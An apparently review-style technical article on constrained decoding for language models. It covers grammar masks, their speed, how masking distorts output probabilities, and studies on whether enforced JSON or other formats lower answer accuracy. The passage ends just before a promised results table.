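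They separate two kinds of error. Miscalibration is how far the output overshoots or falls short in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. A side effect is unrequested change, as a share of the total change. Suppose the shop wants formality to rise by 0.4 and everything else to stay the same, but formality rises by 0.3 and length by 0.4. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side effect is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

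Miscalibration fell from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in the 70B version. Vague words like "slightly" may account for part of what remained. Side effects stayed large, with a median of 0.718 even in Llama 3.3 70B, which did best. Tiny models and a neural scorer therefore don't fully explain the problems in *GenCtrl*, although this was a different task and none of the models is from the current generation.

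Chang and colleagues then tried to improve the results without retraining. It made no real difference to tell the models to change nothing else, give them specific advice on how to raise formality, or have them explain their edits before rewriting. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target helped. The models could evidently write better versions than their first attempts, as in the experiments by Vafa and colleagues.

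## From 2023: decoders that guarantee a format

Keeping the best of many attempts works for a requirement like formality, but a parser rejects a record with even one format error. If 99% of the shop's records are valid, 100 of its 10,000 daily emails still produce a record that the database rejects. The chance of at least one failure also grows when an AI agent makes many calls in a row.

The simplest fix is rejection sampling, which means checking each record and trying again if it is invalid. If a share Z of outputs is valid, each valid one takes 1/Z attempts on average. Few retries are needed when Z is 0.99, but small models were often far below this. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that Llama 3.1 8B wrote valid function calls (requests to run a program, here in JSON) only 62% of the time. It often added an explanation or used the wrong type of value. Retries also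 help less than the 1/Z formula implies, because an email that produces an invalid record once is likely to do so again.

Constrained decoding avoids the retries by blocking invalid tokens during generation. In the same test, it raised the share of valid function calls to 100%.

### From a schema to a mask

The shop's schema limits the "request" field to three values: "refund", "replacement" and "discount". The software first turns this rule into a pattern of characters, in which the vertical bars mean "or":

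```
"request": "(refund|replacement|discount)"
```

It then converts the pattern into a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. From the state after the value's opening quotation mark, an arrow labelled "r" leads towards "refund" and "replacement", and another labelled "d" leads towards "discount". There is no arrow for "m", so the value cannot begin with "money". A text fits the pattern if its characters trace a path from the start state to an accepting state.

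The model writes tokens, though, and a token can hold many characters. For each state, the software needs the set of tokens that keep the text on a valid path. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines this set as

allowed(q) = { w in the vocabulary : δ*(q, w) is a live state }

Here q is the current state, w is a token, and δ*(q, w) is the state the automaton reaches after reading all of w's characters. A state is live if some path from it leads to an accepting state. Requiring δ*(q, w) to be live keeps the model from choosing a token after which the output could no longer match the format.

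Suppose the vocabulary has only seven tokens: `"`, `",`, `rep`, `refund`, `lacement`, `discount` and `money`. The automaton would then allow these tokens while the model fills in Dana's request:

| Value so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| nothing | `"` |
| `"` | `rep`, `refund`, `discount` |
| `"rep` | `lacement` |
| `"refund` | `"` and `",` |

Generation with a mask repeats the following steps for each token:

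1. The base model computes its logits as usual.
2. The software finds the allowed tokens for the current state.
3. It sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero.
4. It picks a token from those that remain, and the automaton moves to the state that token leads to.

The model can end the text only when the automaton is in an accepting state. In terms of probabilities, step 3 divides each allowed token's probability by the total for all allowed tokens, a step called renormalization. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write it as

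P_masked(w) = P(w) / Z if w is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where Z is now the total probability of the allowed tokens at this step. Dana wrote "give me my money back", so after the opening quotation mark the model might give `refund` a probability of 0.45, `money` 0.40, `rep` 0.04 and `discount` 0.01. The other three tokens share the remaining 0.10. The allowed tokens add up to 0.50, and dividing by this total gives 0.90 for `refund`, 0.08 for `rep` and 0.02 for `discount`. `refund` is still 45 times as likely as `discount`, as it was before.

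Step 2 used to be slow because the software checked every token in the vocabulary each time the model generated a token. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) moved this work to before generation. Their program tries each token from every state where the automaton can read its first character, and lists it under each state from which the automaton can read the whole token. The result is an index like the table above. During generation, the software only has to look up the current state, which on average takes no longer for a large vocabulary than for a small one. They released the method as a free library called Outlines.

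### Tokens that cross a boundary

A single token can span two parts of a schema. In the last row of the table, the token `",` contains both the quotation mark that closes the value "refund" and the comma that separates it from the next field. An automaton built for the value alone would reject this token because it allows nothing after the closing quotation mark, even though the model may use the token in most of the JSON it writes. The shop's record has a fixed list of fields, so the software can avoid this problem by building one automaton for the whole record.

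Some formats allow unlimited nesting, such as lists inside lists or brackets inside brackets in program code. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. Software instead describes these formats with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves and each other. To follow the grammar, the software uses a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack that records the rules it has started but not finished.

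Token boundaries are harder to handle with a grammar. In an example from Willard and Louf, a model writing the Python function `foo` produces the tokens `f` and `oo(`. The second token finishes the name and opens the parameter list, so the software has to check it against two parts of the grammar. Dong and colleagues report that Outlines considered only the most recent grammar symbol and could misjudge tokens that covered several.

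### Making the mask fast

A stack can grow without limit, so no index can list every possible situation in advance. Dong and colleagues noticed that the top of the stack is enough to decide whether most tokens are valid. The rest of the stack matters only for tokens that run past the end of the current rule, as `",` does. With the JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there were 1,134 such tokens. Working out in advance which characters can follow each rule cut this number to 120.

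XGrammar therefore stores the answers for nearly the whole vocabulary and checks only the few remaining tokens during generation. This and some improvements to the automaton cut the time to compute a mask from 65.8 milliseconds per token to 0.018. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. When Llama 3.1 8B generated output for a JSON schema, each token took 6.3 milliseconds with the mask and 6.2 without it.

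AI agents brought a new difficulty because an agent may choose among hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, and the list can change with every request. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests that each drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same overall grammar, so storing whole grammars would not help. But 95.6% of the smaller parts had appeared before, and XGrammar-2 reuses these. It also lets the model write freely until it produces a tag that names a tool, then enforces that tool's schema before returning to free text. Preparing the grammars in a set of tool-calling conversations took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the first XGrammar. Generation in a full system was at most 6% slower than without constraints.

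Length limits also cause delays. If the shop caps its summary at 200 characters, a simple automaton needs a separate state for every count from 0 to 200. XGrammar-2 merges most of these states. On a large collection of schemas, this merging alone cut the average preparation time from 535 milliseconds to 5.

Programming languages have much larger grammars than JSON, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to unconstrained generation for Java, Go and Python too. In tests of its own tool, GreatGramma, *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) found that other such tools often crashed or produced incorrect output.

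### How masking changes the odds

The mask keeps any token that could lead to a valid output, however unlikely that output is. This can greatly distort the model's output probabilities. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.9, or B, with probability 0.1. The rest of the output is valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid outputs without a mask | Share with a mask |
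|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

If the shop let the model write freely and kept only the valid outputs, about 9% of them would start with A, compared with 90% with a mask. The mask doesn't change the probabilities of the two tokens, because both have some valid ending. After A, it forces the model to write an ending that it would almost never have written otherwise.

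This could happen with Dana's email. Suppose the model is about to write "repayment", which reasonably describes what Dana wants but isn't on the shop's list. It gives `rep` a probability of 0.9 and `refund` 0.1. The mask allows `rep` because "replacement" starts the same way. At the next step it blocks `ayment`, which leaves only `lacement`. The record is valid, but Dana gets another blender instead of a refund.

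Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked the model Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it wrote correctly about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only "00000" and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only "00000".

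That explains a fall to about 45%. Much of the remaining fall is probably due to the prompt, which did not mention a length, so the model had no indication that the fifth digit was the last. If it chose that digit by a coin toss, about 25% of the strings would end in 1. A user can easily reduce this kind of distortion by describing the required format in the prompt. If the shop's prompt lists the three permitted values, the model is much less likely to start writing "repayment". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded from its experiments the use of a grammar without any mention of the format in the prompt, because that condition produced incoherent text.

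### Correcting the distortion

Rejection sampling has no distortion, but in the example with A and B only 9.9% of outputs are valid, so each valid output would take about ten attempts. A long program in a strict grammar could take millions of attempts. Several groups have looked for a method that gives the same probabilities with less computation.

Park and colleagues start from the rule that FUDGE and GeDi use, with validity as the attribute. The rule multiplies each token's probability by c, the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it wrote freely after that token. An ordinary mask in effect sets c to 1 whenever a valid ending exists and to 0 otherwise. In the example, the true values of c are 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

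Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with the mask's values and corrects them after each output. Suppose the first output is "replacement". The software has recorded that only 1% of the model's probability after `rep` went to valid tokens, so it lowers c for `rep` from 1 to 0.01. On the next attempt, `rep` has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the untried `refund` has a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the chance of `rep` falls from 90% to 8%. Once the software has also sampled "refund", c for that token drops to 0.9 and the chance of `rep` settles at 9%.

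Park and colleagues proved that these estimates converge on the true values as the number of samples grows. In their tests on program writing and sentence parsing, ASAp often produced outputs with a higher probability under the model than those from ordinary masking. But the first output is no better than with ordinary masking, and the estimates apply only to one prompt. The shop needs only one record from each new email, so ASAp would not help it.

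ASAp can also be extremely slow. It can correct for each kind of error only after encountering it, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output. In tests from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), ASAp took 19 seconds per valid sample with one simple grammar, while ordinary masking and the paper's own methods took between 1.7 and 4. With a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, ASAp took about 84 minutes per sample. The paper's alternative, a small model trained in advance to estimate the correction, took 3 to 4 seconds.

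Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied to language models, corrects the odds within a single run by writing several drafts side by side. At each step, the software does three things:

1. It extends every draft by one token, using the mask.
2. It multiplies each draft's weight by Z, the share of the model's probability that the mask allowed at that step.
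3. It copies drafts with high weights and drops drafts with low ones.

With ten drafts, about nine would start with `rep` and one with `refund`. At the next step, Z is 0.01 for each of the nine and 0.9 for the one, so their total weights are 0.09 and 0.9. The draft that starts with `refund` now has 91% of the weight, which is the correct share. But in 35% of runs, all ten drafts would start with `rep` by chance, and reweighting them could not produce one that starts with `refund`.

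The second step can also include checks too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary, such as running a half-written program to see whether it crashes. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten drafts on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were to state the goal of a planning problem in a formal language, design drug-like molecules (scored from 0 to 1), and write SQL queries.

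| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6.3% | 0.132 | 53.1% |
| Mask | 8.6% | 0.189 | 55.9% |
| Mask and corrected weights | 8.3% | 0.228 | 59.7% |
| Mask, corrected weights, content checks, and copying and dropping drafts | 41.9% | 0.577 | 62.0% |

Correcting the distortion alone improved results slightly on two tasks and not at all on the third. Results improved most when the researchers added checks on content, such as simulating a plan to see whether it reached the stated goal. On a fourth task, data-science programs in Python, Llama 3 70B needed no mask because its code was already grammatical. Checking content and managing drafts still raised its accuracy from 21.3% to 40.7%. These results suggest that for many practical tasks, the distortion is a smaller problem than mistakes that no grammar can detect.

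The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also has to write ten drafts instead of one. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a difficult database query. It is harder to justify for Dana's record, because listing the permitted values in the prompt would probably remove most of the distortion.

Adaptive rejection sampling, the method in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), reduces the amount of checking. The software draws one token and checks only that token. If the token is invalid, the software removes it from the distribution and draws again. When the model gives 99% of its probability to valid tokens, the first draw is valid 99% of the time, so the software almost never has to examine the whole vocabulary. The draws also provide an estimate of Z, which sequential Monte Carlo can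 use to set the weights of its drafts. Used alone, adaptive rejection sampling gives the same distorted odds as an ordinary mask.

### Schemas enforced by the vendor

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that its method did not work with OpenAI's models because the company's interface did not give users the full probability distribution over next tokens. Customers had to wait for vendors to apply the mask.

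In August 2024, OpenAI released Structured Outputs, a feature that uses constrained decoding to make a model's output match a schema. On the company's own test of complex schemas, a 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A new version of GPT-4o trained on such schemas matched it 93% of the time, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. The training was still useful because constrained decoding has to change less of the output when the model already tends to follow the schema.

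By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all offered to enforce a JSON schema. Of the vendors that Lee and colleagues tested, only OpenAI could also enforce grammars for XML, Markdown and LaTeX, while Anthropic and xAI were limited to JSON. Anyone who runs a downloaded model has more choice, and the popular serving programs SGLang and vLLM both include XGrammar-2.

### Which schemas the engines can handle

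OpenAI's perfect score does not measure how many everyday schemas its service can enforce. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 real schemas from sources such as public GitHub code and tested six engines on them. The open-source engines all ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Each engine had one attempt per schema, with up to 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and another 40 to generate the output. The table shows the share of all schemas for which each engine's output was valid.

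| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

Outlines did worse than no constraint on the larger schemas, mainly because it ran out of time. OpenAI and Gemini had low figures because they supported only part of the schema language and so rejected most of the schemas. OpenAI accepted 13% of the middle group, and 92% of those produced valid output. Rejecting a schema at the start is better for a customer than producing invalid output later, since the developer can simplify the schema before any email arrives.

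Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on the official test suite for the schema language, which covers 45 groups of features. An engine can fail by rejecting the schema, by blocking valid JSON or by letting invalid JSON through. XGrammar rejected schemas in only three groups but let invalid JSON through in 38. Guidance rejected schemas in 25 groups and let invalid JSON through in one. With an engine like that version of XGrammar, the shop could receive records that break a rule in its schema without seeing an error message, so it should check finished records against the schema with a separate program.

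The engines also differed in speed. On the function calls, Llama 3.1 8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance was faster than the unconstrained model because it skips the model when only one continuation is possible. In Dana's record, the field names and most of the punctuation are fixed, so Guidance can insert them without running the model. Outlines needed 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema, while Guidance needed almost no time.

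To test quality, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B three simple reasoning tasks, with the reasoning and the answer in separate JSON fields. On school arithmetic, accuracy rose from 80.1% without constraints to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. On the other two tasks, it stayed the same or rose by up to 3.3 points. Other researchers have reported lower accuracy on similar tasks, and the cause is disputed.

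Guidance did best on most of these measures, but the Guidance project publishes the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution, though the schemas and code are public. The results are from early 2025, and vendors and engines may support more of the schema language now.

### Valid records that are still wrong

The mask guarantees only that the text so far could become a valid record, so a reply cut off at its length limit still fails. Limiting the length of the summary makes this less likely, but can produce a record that passes every check with an unfinished summary. Once the summary reaches 200 characters, the mask allows only the closing quotation mark, even if the model is in the middle of a sentence.

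The schema needs a value such as "none" for emails that request nothing, just as it does for a missing order number. Otherwise the model will have to invent a request. The output can still break the schema if the model refuses to answer for safety reasons.

Blocking a token can introduce a mistake. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that would normally write 89,000 in a field that allows only digits. If the decoder blocks the comma, the model might add an extra zero and write 890000.

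The mask cannot supply facts that the model has not learned, either. Willard and Louf asked a small version of GPT-2 what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it wrote that he was born in about 1895 "in Mille Medad, near Paris". When they allowed only a four-digit year starting with 19, the output was 1952, but the correct year is 1928.

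## From 2024: whether a required format makes answers worse

GPT-2 gave the wrong year for Chomsky's birth both with and without a mask, so the mask did not make the answer worse. A required format would matter more if a model could solve a problem in plain text but failed when it had to answer in JSON. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how often this happens and what causes it.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, put the same questions to five models in four ways:

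- in plain text, with step-by-step reasoning before the answer
- with an instruction to reply in JSON or a similar notation, using one field for the reasoning and one for the answer
- in JSON mode, a vendor setting that keeps the output valid JSON
- with two-pass formatting, in which the model answers in plain text and a second call converts the reply

One task was to join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "NRDN". The table gives accuracy on this and two other tasks.

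| Model and task | Plain text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school arithmetic | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, school arithmetic | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, last letters | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, medical diagnosis | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

GPT-3.5 scored 1.8% because every one of its replies in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that follows the answer cannot improve it. According to OpenAI's guide, Structured Outputs enforces a schema but JSON mode does not. Tam and colleagues tried Structured Outputs with a later model, GPT-4o mini. With Structured Outputs, it scored 86.1% on last letters, compared with 76.0% in JSON mode and 83.1% in plain text. On arithmetic it scored 91.7%, below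 the 94.6% for plain text.

Some of the other losses came from replies that could not be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku's score on arithmetic fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, and about 60% of those replies failed to parse. Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. This is unconvincing for Claude but convincing for Llama 3 8B on the last-letters task, where nearly every reply to the JSON instruction parsed and accuracy still fell by more than half.

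Two-pass formatting scored almost the same as plain text for most models, as expected, since both start from the same plain-text reply. The required format raised accuracy on tasks that involved picking from a list, such as the diagnosis test with its 49 possible diseases. The shop's "problem" and "request" fields also involve picking from a list, so the diagnosis test is more like the task with Dana's email than the arithmetic is.

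### Prompts that did not match

In November 2024, .txt (also written dottxt), the company that develops the Outlines library, published a reply, *Say What You Mean*, in which Kurt pointed out that the prompts for plain text and JSON mode differed in more than the format. In one of the last-letters tests, the plain-text prompt specified how to phrase the answer. The JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

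Kurt reran the task on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that showed the JSON fields and a solved example. The schema allowed up to 250 characters of reasoning, followed by an answer of exactly four letters. The model scored 73% without a mask and 77% with one. In similar reruns, enforcing the structure raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on arithmetic and from 41% to 44% on a task about tracking objects as people swap them.

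These gains are too small to show that a mask helps. The last-letters test has 150 questions, so a difference of four percentage points is six questions. Kurt's company also has an interest in the result. But the rerun shows that Llama 3 8B can do the task in JSON, with about ten times the accuracy that Tam and colleagues reported for JSON mode.

Other reruns gave mixed results. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* repeated the reasoning tasks on Google's Gemini. On the object-tracking task, the model scored 97.2% in plain text and 86.2% with an enforced schema. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025) studied GPT-4o with causal inference, statistical methods that can help separate the effect of a format from that of the instructions around it. Scores rose in some tests and fell in others, but the analysis found no causal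 effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Room for working

Kurt's schema had a field for reasoning, but many schemas allow only a final answer. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that such schemas can limit what a model can compute.

Suppose the prompt describes a network of one-way streets and asks whether a car can get from one junction to another. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to compute the answer in a single pass through its layers, whose number does not grow with the map. Earlier researchers had shown that one such pass can compute no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit, a network of simple gates with a fixed number of stages regardless of input size. Complexity theorists widely believe that these circuits cannot solve the street problem for maps of every size.

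A model runs once for each token it writes, so writing out its working gives it more computation. Banerjee and colleagues build on a proof that for any procedure a computer can finish in a reasonable number of steps (polynomial in the length of the input), some model with a fixed number of layers can carry it out by writing one token per step. The grammar therefore needs to allow free reasoning before the answer.

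The limit applies only when the grammar has a finite set of possible outputs, so it doesn't cover a schema with an open-ended reasoning field before the answer. It also describes what happens as inputs grow without bound, and doesn't predict any loss on a short email like Dana's.

Their method, also called CRANE, switches the mask on and off during generation. The prompt asks the model to put each formula between the markers `<<` and `>>`. The model writes freely until it produces `<<`. The mask then enforces the grammar until `>>`, after which the model writes freely again. They tested it on word problems with variables in place of numbers, so the answer is a formula.

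| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The mask did almost no harm to models that had to answer at once. Of the nine models in the experiment, one scored a single point lower with the mask, and the others scored the same or slightly higher. The masked models did worse than CRANE mainly because they could not reason before answering. In a problem about hiring a vehicle with some free hours, the masked model wrote a valid formula that charged for the free hours. With free reasoning and no mask, the model's approach was right but it made a syntax error, while CRANE answered correctly.

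CRANE has to change the token probabilities, so a customer cannot add it to a closed model. In *Thinking before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler variant. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that would normally end its reply, and the software then makes it write the answer in the required format within the same call.

### Separating the prompt from the decoder

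All these fixes loosen or delay the mask, which helps only if the mask is the problem. To test this, Lee and colleagues gave each model a prompt that did not mention a format, a prompt that asked for one, and the second prompt again with a mask. The drop in answer quality from the first prompt to the second shows how much asking for the format worsens answers, and any further drop with the mask shows how much enforcing it does.

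They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights and four small closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting documents), and each had a section for reasoning before the answer. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They counted a right answer even if the model broke the format.

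Lee and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each of the 72 combinations of the six open models, three tasks and four formats. The test compares how many questions a change turns from right to wrong with how many it turns from wrong to right. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations, and in 36 of these the format prompt alone had a significant effect. The mask had a significant effect in 15, including three where the prompt alone had none. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

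The averages are a fairer guide than the counts, because a small effect often fails to reach significance in a single combination. The prompt accounts for about 70% of the average loss. The mask's share was larger for JSON in mathematics, possibly because mathematical notation is full of backslashes, which the model must write twice in JSON. There, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points without the mask and 15.6 with it, while SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 without it and 22.8 with it.

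Describing the format better did not solve the problem. When answering math problems in JSON, Qwen3-32B lost 6.4 points with the schema in the prompt, 8.8 with examples, and 5.3 with both. Kurt was repairing a prompt that barely mentioned the format, which may be why Kurt's experience seems to conflict with these results.

The models may lose accuracy because they cut their reasoning short. The formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often when the format changed the reply's length the most, in either direction, and this happened over 40% of the time at the extremes. Some of those changes are due to chance, because Lee and colleagues drew only one reply per question at a temperature of 1, and a second free reply would also have differed from the first.

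### Writing in LaTeX

The shop also cares about the quality of its summaries, which has little to do with arithmetic tests. Lee and colleagues gave five models 500 open-ended writing tasks, asked for the result in LaTeX without using a mask, and had GPT-5.2 judge the quality. Scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The judge might simply have disliked the markup, so they also had it score the prose with the markup removed. Qwen3-8B, which scored 51.5% in free text, still lost 10.1 points, compared with 13.7 when the markup was left in. Two-pass formatting cut the loss in the prose to 2.5 points.

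The result may not carry over to a one-sentence summary in a JSON field, which is much easier to write. The shop could easily check by comparing the summaries in its records with those the same model writes without a required format.

### Models that lost nothing

When Lee and colleagues asked four closed models for a format without a mask, three improved on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. The gains were largest on the logic puzzles, where the models made fewer reasoning errors when they had a template to fill in. Because the vendors don't publish their training methods, outsiders can't tell whether these models were trained on structured output or are simply more capable.

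GPT-5.4 nano also had the worst failure in the study. With a mask for XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, but it lost only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML without a mask. Instead of solving the problems, it put placeholders in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It lost 28.7 points with a LaTeX mask but gained 2.2 with a JSON mask. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same XML task. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the skill did not carry over to other grammars. A customer who needs XML from such a model could ask for JSON and convert it with ordinary code.

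None of the ten models was a flagship even when the study came out in April 2026, so the loss may be smaller still in the models many businesses now use.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a model loses accuracy because it has to reason and format together, separating the two tasks should help. Lee and colleagues tried two-pass formatting with the same model in both calls. The first prompt contained only the question, and the second asked the model to convert its reply to the required format. Compared with asking for the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations, by 6.8 points on average, and lowered it in two.

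In 17 of the 18 model-task pairs, two-pass formatting scored between one point below and eight points above the free prompt. Reformatting an answer should not make it more accurate, so the extra points probably come from the second call finishing or correcting some of the first replies.

The second call can also lower scores. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B lost 36 points when its second prompt contained only a LaTeX grammar, even though its first replies were no worse than before. When examples replaced the grammar, it scored 4.5 points higher than with the free prompt.

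Extended thinking, which gives the model a hidden scratchpad for its reasoning, improved accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11. The average gain was 9.2 points, but thinking also improves free answers. A fairer comparison has the model think before both formatted and free answers, and the difference was then three points or less in most cases. Less than 3% of scratchpad sentences were about formatting, so the model was mostly solving the problem. Thinking did not help when the model had to write in LaTeX, and it made the loss larger in some models.

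Two-pass formatting needs a second call and roughly twice as many tokens. To calculate a partial refund, the shop could first try a single call with a reasoning field before the amount. DECO-G, a method from 2025, avoids the second call by having a small model handle the format alongside the large one.

### Small models and valid wrong answers

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models small enough to run on a phone or a cheap server (0.5 to 1.7 billion weights) on short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. Ray either asked for JSON in the prompt or used a mask that allowed only an answer field.

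| Measure | JSON by instruction | JSON with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Reply matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right, whatever the format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is right and software can use it | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Answer is wrong but matches the schema | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The mask replaced broken replies with wrong ones but barely changed the share of answers that were both right and usable. It made both Qwen2.5 models less accurate, but it made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate because that model rarely produced usable JSON without it. Counting right answers in any format, the accuracy of a larger Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

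In a second test, a 1.5-billion-weight model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries matched the schema with or without a mask, but the mask lowered the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly every error was in the length of the meeting. For example, when a request was for 30 minutes, the masked model wrote 180 minutes.

Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and constraining its output as late as possible. In a smaller experiment with four models, accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that included a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the answer was formatted after the model had solved the problem. Ray also reports that late formatting kept the full 91.5% on the calendar test, but this doesn't support the recommendation, because the software only rewrote entries that were already valid and so could not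 have changed the score.

### What a mask can do to a right answer

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published a proof that seems to rule out results like these. Let Y be a complete answer of T tokens that satisfies the constraint. At each step the mask divides the probability of the chosen token by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens. Multiplying over the steps gives

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

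No Z can exceed 1, so the divisor is at most 1, and the masked probability is at least as high as the original. If the right answer satisfies the constraint, a mask therefore cannot make it less likely, and makes it more likely whenever the model gave some probability to an invalid token at any step of that answer.

The proof is correct, but it guarantees very little. In the earlier example, the model starts with A 90% of the time and then almost always breaks the format. The other 10% of the time, it starts with B and then usually keeps to the format. Suppose the right answer starts with B. The mask removes nothing at the first token, so Z₁ is 1. After B, it removes 10% of the probability, so Z₂ is 0.9, and the chance of the right answer rises only from 0.09 to 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.10.

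| Outcome | No mask | Mask | Free writing, keeping only valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and valid (starts with B) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Wrong but valid (starts with A) | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Invalid | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

The right answer's probability rises by one percentage point, still far below 91%, and the wrong answer becomes a hundred times as likely. In this example, the mask satisfies the theorem but still turns nearly all the visible failures into wrong records.

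The theorem also assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay fixed, so it does not apply to Tam and colleagues' comparison between plain text and JSON. And it assumes that the constraint allows the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a case where it did not. Their prompt asked whether movie reviews were "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

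Ray's calendar result is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Without the mask, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were right, so a mask that removed only invalid entries should have barely changed the score. Either the two prompts differed, or the mask blocked some entries that the validator would have accepted. The second explanation is plausible because constrained decoders often fix the order of the fields and the spacing between them, and a JSON validator ignores both. A small model writing the fields in an unfamiliar order could well make more mistakes. Ray also found that one model's accuracy on the main test changed with the decoding software, which suggests that such details matter.

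### Experiments with the prompt held fixed

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, using the same prompt with and without a mask. They tried reasoning inside a JSON field, free reasoning followed by a JSON answer in the same call, and two-pass formatting with Qwen3-32B making the second call. The table shows accuracy on school arithmetic, where the mask also required the answer to be a non-negative integer.

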